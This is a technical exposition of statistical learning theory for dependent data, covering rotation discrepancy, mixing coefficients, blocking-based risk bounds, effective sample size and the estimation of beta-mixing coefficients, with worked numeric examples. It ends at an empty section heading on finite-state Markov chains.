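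For the golden rotation, θ = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618, and each Fibonacci number 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, … is the denominator of such a fraction. A record of 1,000 steps splits into blocks of 987 and 13, so the number of positions in any arc is within 4 of its expected value, and the gap Γₙ is at most 0.004. For 1,000 independent uniform draws, the gap is typically about 0.04. Every n is a sum of O(log n) Fibonacci numbers, so the gap under the golden rotation is O((log n)/n).

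Robertson (2024), in *Low Discrepancy Digital Kronecker-Van der Corput Sequences*, states a more general result, due to Harald Niederreiter. The gap is at most of order (log n)/n whenever θ is *badly approximable*, which means that b times the distance from bθ to the nearest whole number stays above some positive constant for every positive whole number b. For the golden ratio, this product never falls below 0.38. By a theorem of Wolfgang Schmidt, every sequence of points, random or not, has a gap at least of order (log n)/n for infinitely many n.

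A number is badly approximable if its continued-fraction coefficients are bounded (*Variants of the Littlewood conjecture, their connection to uniformly distributed sequences*, 2025). The coefficients of the golden ratio are all 1 and those of √2 − 1 are all 2, so the rotation by √2 − 1 in the earlier examples has the same rate. According to *An improvement on Furstenberg's intersection problem* (2018), almost every angle comes close to this rate, with a gap of order at most (log n)(log log n)²/n.

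The exceptions include the *Liouville numbers*. As Constantine and Furno (2016), in *Everywhere divergence of the one-sided ergodic Hilbert transform and Liouville numbers*, define them, these are the irrational numbers θ such that, for every v ≥ 1, some fraction a/b satisfies |θ − a/b| < 1/bᵛ⁺¹. Rotation by such a number stays close, for a very long time, to a rotation that visits only b points. During the first n = bᵛ/2 steps the path drifts by at most 1/(2b) from those points. Between two neighbouring points an arc of length 1/(2b) remains empty, so

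Γₙ ≥ 1/(2b) = ½ · (2n)^(−1/v).

This happens for arbitrarily large n and for every v, so the gap shrinks more slowly than any power of n.

Between these extremes, *Quantum Dynamical Bounds for Quasi-Periodic Operators with Liouville Frequencies* (2025) gives explicit upper bounds on the gap. If the distance from bθ to the nearest whole number is at least a constant times b^(−γ) for every positive integer b, the gap is at most of order n^(−1/γ), up to a power of log n. For certain Liouville numbers whose rational approximations improve at a limited rate, the bound still tends to zero, but more slowly than any power of n.

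No single convergence rate holds for all irrational angles. For any n, choose an irrational θ within 1/(100n) of 1/10. The first n positions then stay within 0.01 of ten evenly spaced points, always on the same side of them, so they leave a gap of at least 0.09. *Quantitative time-averaged spherical means along equidistributed spirals* (2026) finds the same contrast in a related averaging problem, with a rate for angles that fractions approximate poorly but no common rate for all rationally independent angles.

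The fast rate under the golden rotation also depends on the class of sets. Krengel's theorem applies to this rotation too, so some sets on the circle have frequencies that converge as slowly as desired, although the frequencies of all arcs converge fast.

### A limit for each process

For a countable class of finite VC dimension, each ergodic process has a sufficient sample size, but no single sample size is sufficient for all ergodic processes.

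A risk bound requires more information about the process than ergodicity provides. *Local stability of ergodic averages* (2007) explains that if a program can compute an ergodic map and the function to average, then one can also compute a bound on how fast the averages converge in mean square. A learner who has only the observed data has no such program.

The learner could instead wait until the frequencies stop changing. Some stability of this kind does come with a time limit that holds for every stationary process. Let U and V be the frequencies of a set A in the first and second halves of a record of 2n steps. The frequency in the whole record is (U + V)/2, so doubling the record from n to 2n steps changes the frequency by (U − V)/2 in absolute value. Since U and V have the same mean and variance,

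E[((U − V)/2)²] = Var Pₙ(A) − Var P₂ₙ(A).

Over K doublings starting from a single observation, these differences add up to at most the variance of the first observation's indicator, which is at most 1/4. At least one doubling therefore has a mean square change of at most 1/(4K). For any process, at least one of the first 25 doublings, which cover about 34 million steps, has a root mean square change of at most 0.1.

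But a frequency can be stable without being close to the probability. In the two-state chain with q = 0.00001, the frequency of label 1 is usually 0 or 1 after 500 labels and unchanged after 1,000, although the probability of label 1 is 2/3.

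## Mixing conditions and the effective sample size

On the slow two-state chains, one label still predicts the label thousands of steps later, so even a long record holds little information. A forecaster who knows how quickly this dependence fades can treat observations far enough apart as nearly independent and apply the theorem for independent data to them. The resulting bound has the same form, with n replaced by a smaller number called the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent observations that would support the same bound.

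### Three mixing coefficients

The coefficient α(a) is the largest value of |P(A and B) − P(A)·P(B)| for a past event A and an event B at least a steps later. With the same A and B, the other two usual coefficients are

φ(a) = the largest value of |P(B given A) − P(B)|, where P(A) > 0,

β(a) = the largest value of ½ · Σᵢ Σⱼ |P(Aᵢ and Bⱼ) − P(Aᵢ)·P(Bⱼ)|.

In the formula for β, the events A₁, A₂, … form a finite partition of the possible pasts, and B₁, B₂, … a finite partition of the possible futures. A process is *φ-mixing* if φ(a) tends to zero.

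Two other formulas for β(a) are easier to interpret. In *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, Mohri and Rostamizadeh define β(a) as the largest amount by which knowing the past changes the probability of a later event, averaged over all pasts. The coefficient φ(a) uses the largest change over all pasts instead of the average, so it is at least as large as β(a). In *Nonparametric risk bounds for time-series forecasting*, McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish (2016) define β(a) as the *total variation distance* between the joint distribution of past and future and the distribution they would have if they were independent. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event.

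φ-mixing implies β-mixing because β(a) ≤ φ(a), but Bradley notes that the converse is false. β-mixing implies α-mixing, so φ-mixing is the strongest of the three conditions. For the chain of wet and dry days, β(a) and φ(a) both equal 0.8ᵃ/2.

### Processes that mix and processes that do not

A Markov chain is *irreducible* if it can reach every state from every other. It is *aperiodic* if its possible return times to a state have no common divisor above 1. For a stationary chain with finitely many states, Bradley lists these two properties together as equivalent to α-mixing and to stronger conditions. When they hold, all three coefficients fall at least exponentially fast. With countably many states, the two properties together are still equivalent to β-mixing, but the coefficients can fall slowly.

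A Gaussian autoregression shows the difference between β and φ. Suppose each value is half the previous one plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The influence of a typical starting value halves at each step, and β(a) is close to 2⁻ᵃ/π for large a. But φ(a) = 1 for every a, because the start has a tiny but positive probability of exceeding 100·2ᵃ. When it does, the value a steps later is almost certainly above 50, which otherwise almost never happens.

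McDonald and colleagues note that β-mixing also holds for ARMA and GARCH models, which economists often use. ARMA models build each value from past values and past noise, and in GARCH models the size of today's fluctuations depends on earlier ones.

A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1, with a random first value, is ergodic but satisfies none of the three conditions. The first value determines all later ones, so α(a) = 1/4 and β(a) = φ(a) = 1/2 at every distance. Some autoregressions fail too, including the earlier example where each day's value encodes all the coin tosses so far. Each day's value is half the previous one plus half of a new toss, with heads counting as 1. The noise takes only two values, and each day's value determines all earlier ones, so β(a) = 1 for every a.

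### Replacing distant observations with independent copies

Take q blocks of observations, with each block starting at least a steps after the previous one ends. Now imagine *independent copies*, blocks with the same individual distributions that have no influence on one another. For any event about the q blocks, the true probability and the probability for the copies differ by at most

(q − 1) · β(a).

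The proof replaces one block at a time, starting with the last, which it treats as the future and the earlier blocks as the past. Because β(a) is a total variation distance, replacing the last block with an independent copy changes the probability of any event by at most β(a). Repeating this step backward through the sequence makes all the blocks independent after q − 1 replacements. The expectation of a function with values between 0 and M therefore changes by at most (q − 1)Mβ(a).

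The coefficient α(a) does not give this bound because it measures the dependence between one past event and one future event at a time, while the event "some rule in the class has a large gap" involves all the blocks together.

Suppose that the sample averages of a family of functions converge uniformly with probability one for independent draws from a distribution P. *A note on uniform laws of averages for dependent processes* (Nobel and Dembo, 1993) proves that the same is true for every β-mixing process whose single observations have distribution P, if the family meets a mild measurability condition. Replacement by independent copies gives a short proof of this theorem.

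A record of qa observations can be split into interleaved subsequences of q observations spaced a steps apart. For a class of sets, the gap for the whole record is at most the average of the gaps for the subsequences. The expected gap for each subsequence exceeds that for q independent draws by at most (q − 1)β(a). By the subadditive argument in Steele's paper, Γₙ converges to a constant that is at most its expected value at any sample size. As a grows with q fixed, (q − 1)β(a) tends to zero, so this constant is at most the expected gap for q independent draws, which tends to zero as q grows.

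The proof gives no rate, because a must be large enough to make β(a) small, and β-mixing puts no bound on how large that is. For countable classes of finite VC dimension, Adams and Nobel later proved convergence assuming only ergodicity. The 1993 theorem also covers classes of infinite VC dimension that converge under P. For example, the class of arcs and their next rotations does not converge on the rotating circle, but it converges for every β-mixing process whose individual observations are uniform on the circle.

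### Blocking and the risk bound

Yu (1994), in *Rates of Convergence for Empirical Processes of Stationary Mixing Sequences*, obtained rates by comparing the sequence with independent blocks, an approach that goes back to Sergei Bernstein. The basic method begins by cutting a sample of n = 2μa examples into 2μ consecutive blocks of length a. The average loss over the whole sample is the mean of two averages, one over the odd-numbered blocks and one over the even-numbered blocks. If the uniform gap Γₙ exceeds ε, the gap for one of these two halves must also exceed ε. By stationarity both halves have the same distribution, so

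P(Γₙ > ε) ≤ 2 · P(the gap for the odd blocks exceeds ε).

The even blocks now only separate the odd ones. Replacing the μ odd blocks with independent copies changes the probability on the right by at most (μ − 1)β(a).

The learner can then treat each independent block as a single observation. A rule's loss on a block is the fraction of its a examples that the rule gets wrong. The 1971 proof works for these losses if the shuffle exchanges whole blocks between the first and second samples. The two samples together contain 2μa = n examples, on which the class produces at most m(n) patterns of errors. For μ ≥ 2/ε², the result is

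P(Γₙ > ε) ≤ 8 · m(n) · exp(−ε²μ/8) + 2(μ − 1)β(a).

The exponent contains the number of blocks μ where the inequality for independent data has n, and the last term accounts for the dependence in the data. Sauer's lemma bounds m(n) as before.

*Rates of uniform convergence of empirical means with mixing processes* (Karandikar and Vidyasagar, 2002) derived explicit rates for functions with values between 0 and 1. Mohri and Rostamizadeh later measured the richness of a class by its *Rademacher complexity*, which is twice the expected size of the largest signed average over the class, with random signs as in symmetrization. Since symmetrization fails for dependent observations, their proof applies it to independent blocks. It bounds the expected gap by the Rademacher complexity for μ independent draws, then uses the fact that changing one block moves the gap by at most 1/μ.

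For a class of rules, the random signs turn this into a VC bound with small constants. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h in the class satisfies

R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √(2·log m(μ)/μ) + √(log(2/δ′)/(2μ)), where δ′ = δ − 2(μ − 1)β(a).

The block length must be large enough to make δ′ positive. The first square root arises because the hypothesis is chosen from a class, and it now depends on the number of error patterns on μ points rather than n.

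### A sample of 100,000 observations

Suppose a learner has 100,000 dependent examples and knows that β(a) is at most exp(−a/5), as it is for the chain of wet and dry days. Blocks of length 70 give μ = 714, with 40 examples left over. Replacing the odd blocks with independent ones adds at most 713·exp(−14), or about 0.0006, to the failure probability, and this term appears twice in the bound.

For a class of VC dimension 3, Sauer's lemma allows at most about 61 million error patterns on 714 points. With δ = 0.05, the two square roots are 0.224 and 0.051, so every rule's marginal risk is at most 0.28 above its empirical risk. For VC dimension 100 the margin is 0.95, which is almost uninformative because risk cannot exceed 1. With 100,000 independent examples, the same kind of bound gives margins of about 0.03 for VC dimension 3 and 0.13 for VC dimension 100.

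Shorter blocks are more numerous but further from independent. The table shows the margins for δ = 0.05.

| Block length a | Blocks μ | Dependence cost 2(μ − 1)β(a) | Margin, VC dimension 3 | Margin, VC dimension 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.09 | no bound | no bound |
| 60 | 833 | 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| 70 | 714 | 0.001 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 500 | 0.000002 | 0.32 | above 1 |

To reduce the margin for VC dimension 100 to 0.28, the learner needs about 18,000 blocks of length 86, which takes 3 million observations. The inequality with the 1971 constants is much weaker, and with blocks of length 70 it gives a margin of 0.66 even for VC dimension 3.

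The VC dimension describes the worst possible set of inputs, and the actual inputs may be much simpler. Mohri and Rostamizadeh give a second bound, in which the learner computes the complexity of the class from μ of its own observations, spaced 2a steps apart. For example, if each rule in the class predicts tomorrow's weather from whether each of the last three days was wet or dry, there are only 8 possible inputs. The class then produces at most 2⁸ = 256 error patterns on a given sample, regardless of its VC dimension on richer inputs. If the examples again satisfy β(a) ≤ exp(−a/5), this bound guarantees a margin of about 0.43 with 714 blocks.

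Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Margin Certificates for Voting Classifiers under Mixing Dependence*, apply that second bound to classifiers that take a weighted vote among a finite set H of base rules. The score of a vote lies between −1 and 1, and its *margin* on an example is positive if the vote is right and larger if it is more decisive. With probability at least 1 − δ, the marginal risk of every such vote is at most the fraction of examples with margin θ or less, plus

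(4/θ) · √(2·log(2|H|)/μ) + 3 · √(log(4/δ″)/(2μ)), where δ″ = δ − 4(μ − 1)β(a).

With 100 base rules, θ = 1/2 and the same 714 blocks, the first term alone is 0.97. With 10,000 blocks and a similarly small dependence penalty, the two terms add up to about 0.31.

### Spaced and interleaved samples

A learner can also use independent copies without blocking, by keeping every a-th observation and discarding the rest. Habib and Shihab prove that any theorem for independent draws then holds for the q remaining observations, with an extra failure probability of at most (q − 1)β(a). With a = 70, the learner keeps 1,429 of the 100,000 observations, and the margin for VC dimension 3 falls to 0.20. The empirical risk in this bound is the average loss on those 1,429 observations, so the learner must train on them alone or at least evaluate its rule on them. *Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds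 for Temporal Networks* (2025) uses such a spaced sample to bound the risk of temporal convolutional networks, which are neural networks that forecast from a window of past values.

The learner can keep all the data by splitting the record into *a* interleaved subsequences, as in the proof of the Nobel–Dembo theorem. Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2025) use this approach in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*. The bound must hold for all *a* subsequences at once, so the total dependence term is close to *n*β(*a*). With *a* = 80, this term is about 0.011, each subsequence has 1,250 observations, and the margin for VC dimension 3 is 0.23, slightly better than with blocks.

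The blocks need not have equal lengths. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025), which studies prediction sets meant to contain the next value with a stated probability, uses one length for the kept blocks and another for the skipped blocks. The skipped length then controls the error from dependence, and the kept length controls how many observations each block averages. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026), on risk scenarios for investment portfolios, allows every gap to be different. The error term for replacing the blocks with independent copies is then the sum of β over the actual gaps.

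### Why the effective sample size contains a logarithm

The block length a must be large enough that β(a) is much smaller than 1/μ, because replacing the dependent blocks with independent ones adds 2(μ − 1)β(a) to the probability bound. In the example, blocks of length 7 would give 7,142 blocks, and β(7) is about 0.25. The added term would then be about 3,500, which makes the bound useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If β(a) falls exponentially, the block length must grow like log n, and the number of blocks like n/log n.

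If β(a) ≤ B·exp(−a/τ) with B and τ at least 1, Habib and Shihab give τ·log(8Bn/δ), rounded up, as a safe block length a. In the example this is 83, which leaves 602 blocks. Before seeing the data, the learner must fix either one block length or a short list of lengths with δ divided among them.

*Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (Poudel, 2026) computes the block length for a two-state Markov chain from its transition probabilities. Let g ≤ 1 be the sum of the two switching probabilities, and let C be the reciprocal of the smaller long-run frequency. The block length is log(nC)/g, rounded up, so that β is at most 1/n at that distance. For the wet and dry days, g = 0.2 and C = 2, so 100,000 days give blocks of length 62 and an effective sample size of 1,612.

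Poudel then puts the effective sample size into a VC bound for independent data without adding a term for dependence to the failure probability. Habib and Shihab warn against this substitution, and *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) also calls it insufficient for a bound over a whole class. In Poudel's setting, a proof with alternating blocks would roughly halve the number of blocks and add at most 1/62 (about 0.016) to the failure probability.

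*Minimax Optimality and Spectral Routing for Majority-Vote Ensembles under Markov Dependence* (2026) bounds the Rademacher complexity of a class of VC dimension d by a multiple of √(d·T/n), where T is the mixing time of a Markov chain. If T is the time at which the dependence falls to a fixed level such as 1/4, blocking alone gives a bound that is larger by a factor of order √(log n), because blocks of length T have the problem just described.

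### When dependence fades slowly

In some processes, dependence fades slowly. Suppose weather comes in spells, each new spell is equally likely to be wet or dry, and a spell lasts at least ℓ days with probability 1/ℓ². Long spells are rare but cover many days, and the chance that days t and t + a lie in the same spell is about 0.6/a. The coefficient β(a) is then at least about 0.3/a, so it cannot fall exponentially.

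If β(a) = a⁻ʳ, the dependence term is roughly n/a^(r+1), so a must be at least of order n^(1/(r+1)) to keep it bounded. The number of blocks is then at most of order n^(r/(r+1)), and the margin, ignoring logarithms, shrinks like n^(−r/(2r+2)). The next table gives margins for n = 100,000, VC dimension 3 and δ = 0.05, with block lengths that keep the dependence term just below 0.025.

| Decay of β(a) | Block length | Blocks | Margin | Rate as n grows |
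|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/a | 2,000 | 25 | above 1 | n^(−1/4) |
| 1/a² | 160 | 312 | 0.40 | n^(−1/3) |
| 1/a⁴ | 21 | 2,380 | 0.16 | n^(−2/5) |

The last margin is smaller than the one for β(a) = exp(−a/5), although an exponential eventually falls faster than any power. This exponential stays larger than the power law until a reaches about 90, and only samples of around 150 million or more need blocks that long. At realistic sample sizes, the scale of the dependence can matter more than whether it decays exponentially.

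Yu proved a better rate for slowly mixing sequences than the calculation above gives. When the coefficients fall slightly faster than n⁻ˢ, the uniform gap over a VC class is of order n^(−s/(1+s)). For s = 1/2 this is n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/6).

A block's average loss varies less than a single loss, but the calculation does not use this. For losses between 0 and 1, the covariance of two losses k steps apart is at most β(k). If β(k) is of order k⁻ˢ with s below 1, the average over a block of length a has variance of order a⁻ˢ. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance as well as the range, then gives a gap of order √(a⁻ˢ/μ) + 1/μ, up to logarithms. With a of order n^(1/(1+s)), both terms are of order n^(−s/(1+s)), which is Yu's rate. At s = 1 this rate reaches n^(−1/2), the rate for independent data, and a larger s cannot improve it.

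### Unbounded losses and forecasts from the whole past

The bounds so far assume losses between 0 and 1, but errors in forecasting a price or a river level have no natural upper limit. McDonald and colleagues assume only that the root mean square loss is at most M for every forecast in the class. If a forecast uses the last k values, neighbouring kept blocks are effectively k steps closer together, so the dependence term becomes 2μβ(a − k). For linear forecasts from k past values, the growth function of the losses is at most (2en/(k + 1))^(k+1).

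Solving their inequality for the margin gives

M · √(κ(4 − log κ)/2), where κ = 4·log(8m/δ′)/μ,

m is that growth function, and δ′ is δ minus the dependence cost. (Their corollary has an extra factor of e² that does not follow from the theorem.) For k = 2 and 714 blocks of length 70, the margin is about 0.80M. The bound is useful only if M is small compared with the differences in risk that matter to the forecaster.

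Amorino and colleagues allow squared errors with unbounded data and measure the richness of the class by the number of small regions needed to cover the parameters. If β(a) ≤ a^(−ζ) with ζ > 4, T observations have an effective sample size of T^((ζ−4)/(ζ+2)). For ζ = 10, the exponent is 1/2, so 100,000 observations count as about 316. Blocking with bounded losses gives the exponent 10/11 for the same ζ. The exponent is smaller with unbounded data because the difference between an observation and its independent copy can be arbitrarily large, and the bound on its average size includes a fractional power of β(a), which is much larger than β(a) itself.

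Many forecasting methods use every past value. The Kalman filter, for example, updates an estimate of a hidden state after each observation. The windows these methods use overlap completely, so no gap separates the blocks. McDonald and colleagues limit the forecast to the last k values and add the resulting error to the bound. That error shrinks exponentially in k for the stable linear systems they study, but a larger k requires longer blocks and leaves fewer of them.

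In *Empirical Risk Minimization for Time Series*, Brownlees and Llorens-Terrazas (2021) avoid the cut-off by treating the series and its running forecast together as one Markov chain. They prove that α(a) for this chain falls exponentially, at a rate that holds for every forecast in the class. Because α-mixing does not let them replace whole blocks with independent copies, they apply a concentration inequality to one forecast at a time and cover the class with finitely many forecasts. The risk of ERM then approaches the lowest risk in the class, even if no forecast in the class matches the process that generated the data. The result covers autoregressions observed with noise and stochastic volatility models, in which a hidden process sets the size of the fluctuations.

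All these bounds require the forecaster to supply an upper limit on the mixing coefficients. McDonald and colleagues point out that β(a) can be estimated from a single path, but only if the process is β-mixing, which cannot be verified from data. For squared loss, *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (2024) gives conditions under which the leading term of the bound depends on the full sample size, without the reduction that blocking causes.

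## Tighter bounds and estimating the strength of dependence

Blocking treats 100,000 days of weather as 714 independent observations. Part of this reduction reflects real dependence between days, and part comes from the method of proof.

### When dependence really costs data

Suppose a process keeps its current example (x, y) with probability 1 − 1/τ at each step and otherwise draws a fresh, independent one. A record of n steps holds about n/τ fresh examples, and the repeats add no information. The lower bounds for independent data therefore apply with n/τ in place of n. For a class of VC dimension d with 0–1 loss, every learner needs on the order of τ(d + log(1/δ))/ε² steps for agnostic learning and τ(d + log(1/δ))/ε for realizable learning. Since β(a) is at most (1 − 1/τ)ᵃ, blocks only a logarithmic factor longer than τ suffice, so blocking is nearly optimal for agnostic learning here.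 *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* describes this kind of repetition as the worst case, in which dividing the sample size by the block length is correct.

Most processes lose less. In the chain of wet and dry days, the covariances between days make the variance of the share of wet days about nine times as large as it would be for independent days, so 100,000 days give about as precise an estimate of that share as 11,000 independent days would. Now suppose instead that the weather changes with probability 0.9 each day. β(a) is still 0.8ᵃ/2, but wet and dry days tend to alternate, so their deviations cancel and the variance is a ninth of its value for independent days. The 100,000 days then give as precise an estimate as 900,000 independent days would. β(a) therefore measures how strong the dependence is, but not whether it makes the estimate more or less precise.

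Standard blocking proofs miss this difference because, like Hoeffding's inequality, they ignore the variance of a block's average loss. For one rule and n observations in independent blocks of length k, Bernstein's inequality bounds the gap between average loss and risk by about

2√(v·log(1/δ)/n) + 4k·log(1/δ)/(3n),

where v is the variance of a block's total loss divided by k. The block length appears directly only in the second term, which shrinks like 1/n. Suppose 100,000 observations are in fact independent, but the forecaster groups them into blocks of 70 anyway. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives a gap of 0.032 and Bernstein's gives 0.008.

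This advantage is harder to keep for a whole class. ERM has to distinguish the best rule from others close to it, whose losses rarely differ from its own. The variance of the difference is therefore small, and the second term becomes as large as the first. The block length then reappears in the main rate unless the class satisfies a further condition.

### Squared loss on Markov data

Suppose a forecaster predicts a river's inflow from whether the day is wet or dry, and the measurement errors are independent with variance σ². Least squares, which is ERM with squared loss, returns the average inflow on wet days and the average on dry days. The error of each average depends on how many such days the n-day record contains, about n/2, not on how they cluster. The excess risk is about 2σ²/n, the same as if the weather were independent from day to day.

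Now suppose the forecaster ignores the weather and always predicts the same number. The best constant forecast has errors that depend on the weather, so they persist from day to day. If the weather accounts for nearly all the variation in inflow, the excess risk is about nine times what it would be if the days were independent.

Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, proved lower bounds for both situations. They studied linear forecasts with d weights on Markov chains with *mixing time* at most τ. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the chain's distribution is within 1/4 of its long-run distribution in total variation, from any starting state. In the agnostic setting, where the errors may depend on the input, every method has a worst-case excess risk of at least order τσ²d/n once n is large enough. The proof constructs two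 chains that produce the same data up to time n with high probability but have different best weights. Keeping only about one observation in every τ, up to logarithms, nearly attains this bound.

If the errors are independent of the inputs, the lower bound is of order σ²d/n, without the factor τ, and a parallel version of stochastic gradient descent nearly achieves it. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each observation, can be worse by a factor of τ.

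Dependence can delay learning even when there is no noise. Let 1/κ be a lower limit on the mean square of the inputs in every direction. Bresler and colleagues proved that, for some constant C, the worst-case excess risk is at least

((κ − 1)/κ²) · (1 − C/(τκ))ⁿ.

This becomes small only when n is well above τκ. The *burn-in* is the initial period before a method reaches its eventual rate. *Experience replay* stores past observations and trains on random draws from the store. For one special chain, a Gaussian autoregression, it shortens the burn-in by a factor of about √τ relative to ordinary gradient descent.

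### Paying for dependence only in the burn-in

Ziemann and Tu (2022) extended the favourable case to more general classes in *Learning with little mixing*. They assumed that each outcome equals f*(Xₜ) plus noise, where f* belongs to the class and the noise has mean zero given the past and the current input. The excess risk of least squares is then at most the usual bound for independent inputs plus a burn-in term.

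The proof treats the noise and the inputs separately. The noise averages out whatever the inputs are, so it adds no more error than it would with independent inputs. Dependence between inputs matters only because the observed path might miss the places where some function in the class differs from f*. Ziemann and Tu therefore need only a one-sided guarantee that a function far from f* on average is also fairly far from it along the path.

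They obtain this guarantee from a condition on every difference f between a member of the class and f*:

E[f⁴] ≤ C · (E[f²])^α, with α > 1,

where the expectations average over the path. This excludes functions that differ from f* only on very rare inputs. For an irreducible, aperiodic chain with finitely many states, every class satisfies it with α = 2 and C equal to the reciprocal of the smallest state probability. For wet and dry days, their theorem gives a burn-in term of at most a constant times exp(−n/1,435), which is negligible at 100,000 days. The theorem also allows some processes whose dependence fades only like a power of the time gap.

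*Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* drops the assumption that f* describes the data correctly, provided that the class is convex. For a class with d parameters, the leading term in the excess risk of least squares is of order v(d + log(1/δ))/n, where v is a variance that includes the covariances over time. The factor of nine for the constant forecast therefore remains. The block length affects only smaller terms. The result requires a condition similar to the one above, which compares the higher moments of each function with its mean square.

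For VC classes with 0–1 loss, these two results cover only special cases. Squared loss equals 0–1 loss when labels and predictions are all 0 or 1. The difference f between two rules is then always 0 or ±1, so if the rules disagree with probability p, both E[f²] and E[f⁴] equal p. Ziemann and Tu's condition becomes p ≤ C·p^α, which fails when p is small enough. Threshold rules on a continuous input can disagree with arbitrarily small probability, so they violate both this condition and the moment condition of the 2024 paper. The factor τ is unavoidable for such a class even in the realizable case, as the process that repeats its examples shows.

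A chain with finitely many states avoids this problem, because any two different rules disagree with probability at least that of the least likely state. But a set of 0–1 rules is not convex, which leaves the assumption that f* describes the data correctly. For 0–1 rules, this assumption means that some rule is always right.

### Linear systems without mixing

For linear systems, slower mixing can even make learning easier. In *Learning Without Mixing*, Simchowitz, Mania and colleagues (2018) studied systems whose next state is a fixed matrix A times the current state, plus independent Gaussian noise. They proved that least squares estimates A from a single path if no eigenvalue of A exceeds 1 in absolute value. This condition allows random walks, which never mix and are not stationary.

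For a single number with multiplier a, the estimation error is of order

- √((1 − |a|)·log(1/δ)/n) when |a| is clearly below 1;
- log(1/δ)/n when |a| is within about 1/n of 1;
- log(1/δ)/|a|ⁿ when |a| is larger.

After 10,000 steps the standard error is about 0.01 for a = 0, 0.0044 for a = 0.9 and 0.0014 for a = 0.99. When a is close to 1, past noise accumulates and produces large states, which make a easier to estimate because the noise of a single step is small by comparison. This argument relies on the system being linear, and the result concerns the accuracy of a parameter estimate and gives no bound for VC classes.

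### Generic chaining

Another line of work improves the part of the bound that depends on the richness of the class. *Generic chaining*, due to Michel Talagrand, partitions the set of parameters into successively finer cells, with at most 2^(2ᵏ) at stage k. For each parameter, it adds up the diameters of the cells that contain it, with larger weights at later stages, and it chooses the partitions to make the largest such sum as small as possible. Simpler covering arguments use the same distance for all cells at a stage, so they can overestimate the richness of classes with an uneven shape.

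Amorino and colleagues use generic chaining, but their bound still depends on the effective sample size instead of the full one. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* also uses generic chaining, but it treats the variance and the range of the losses separately, which moves the block length into the smaller terms. So generic chaining alone does not recover the data lost to blocking.

### Estimating β(a) from one path

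Researchers long had no good way to estimate the mixing rates that blocking bounds require, as Cosma Shalizi noted in a reading list, *Statistical Learning Theory with Dependent Data* (2009). *Estimating beta-mixing coefficients via histograms* (McDonald, Shalizi and Schervish, 2011) gave the first estimator of β(a) from a single path.

The estimator replaces the whole past and future with two windows of length d that are a steps apart. It takes half the total absolute difference between the histogram of the pair of windows and the histogram the pair would have if the windows were independent. For wet and dry days with d = 1 and a = 1, the four combinations have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, while each would have probability 0.25 if the days were independent. Half the total difference is 0.4, which equals β(1).

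Short windows can miss dependence. Suppose each binary value is the sum of the previous two, modulo 2, flipped with probability 0.01. Any two consecutive values are then independent fair coin tosses, so windows of length 1 give an estimate of β(1) near 0. But the previous two values predict the next with 99% accuracy, so β(1) is at least 0.49.

McDonald and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to β(a) for every stationary β-mixing process with a sufficiently smooth density, if the windows lengthen slowly and the bins shrink as the record grows. For a Markov process whose memory is at most d steps, they show that the expected error is of order √(W(n)/n), where W(n) grows more slowly than log n. In three simulated examples, the estimator recovered known rates well in the simple settings.

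Bins that are too small bias the estimate upwards, because even independent data look dependent in a sparse histogram. The forecaster can choose the bin width using an artificial series with a known coefficient, made by repeating or resampling blocks of the real data.

The method gives no usable confidence interval. *Estimating β-mixing coefficients* (2011), an earlier paper on the same estimator, bounds the probability of a large error, but the bound contains the unknown β.

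### Two forecasting examples

McDonald and colleagues used these estimates to compute risk bounds for real forecasts. They forecast the logarithm of the squared daily return on IBM shares, a measure of volatility, using 12,541 days of data from 1962 to 2011. They compared a stochastic volatility model, an autoregression on the last two values and the overall mean. The loss was the absolute error, and the bounds hold with 95% probability.

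| Forecast | Average loss on the sample | Risk bound |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic volatility | 1.44 | 15.92 |
| Autoregression | 1.49 | 15.00 |
| Mean | 1.51 | 12.63 |

McDonald and colleagues conclude that the volatility model's 5% improvement over the mean may be due to overfitting, but the bounds are too loose to be informative. They assume that every forecast has a root mean square loss of at most M = 2.22, so the risk cannot exceed 2.22. Even without the unneeded factor of e² in their corollary, the bounds for the autoregression and the mean are higher than this, at about 3.3 and 3.0.

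The estimate of β is also too imprecise for this use. The volatility model had 538 blocks, so the 95% guarantee requires a β below about 0.00005 at a distance of 9 days. With 12,541 observations, the theoretical error of the histogram estimate is on the order of 0.02. The estimate was 0.017 at 8 days and 0 beyond that. The calculation used 0, which McDonald and colleagues say is presumably an underestimate. In their fitted model, the hidden volatility keeps 99.6% of its value from one day to the next, so about 96% remains after 9 days.

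The other example is a standard business cycle model, fitted to 245 quarters of US output, consumption, investment and hours worked. McDonald and colleagues estimated an effective sample size of at most about 25. The average loss on the sample was 0.046 and the bound was 2.29, about 50 times larger. Here M was 0.1, so the bound was again weaker than the assumption behind it.

### Why a slow process can look fast

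Better estimators cannot solve this problem without assumptions about the process. For example, a process might switch between a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. It starts with either coin with equal probability and switches with probability one in a billion at each toss. With probability 0.49995, it uses the first coin for all of the first 100,000 tosses, and the record is then indistinguishable from independent tosses of that coin. But the process's β(a) is about 1/2, rather than 0, even at a distance of 100,000, because one can tell from past tosses which coin is in use.

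A 95% confidence upper limit on β(100) fails here for the same reason as the limits on risk for the slow two-state chains. Even on the independent tosses, where the true β is 0, this limit must be about 1/2 or more at least about 90% of the time.

### Markov chains with finitely many states

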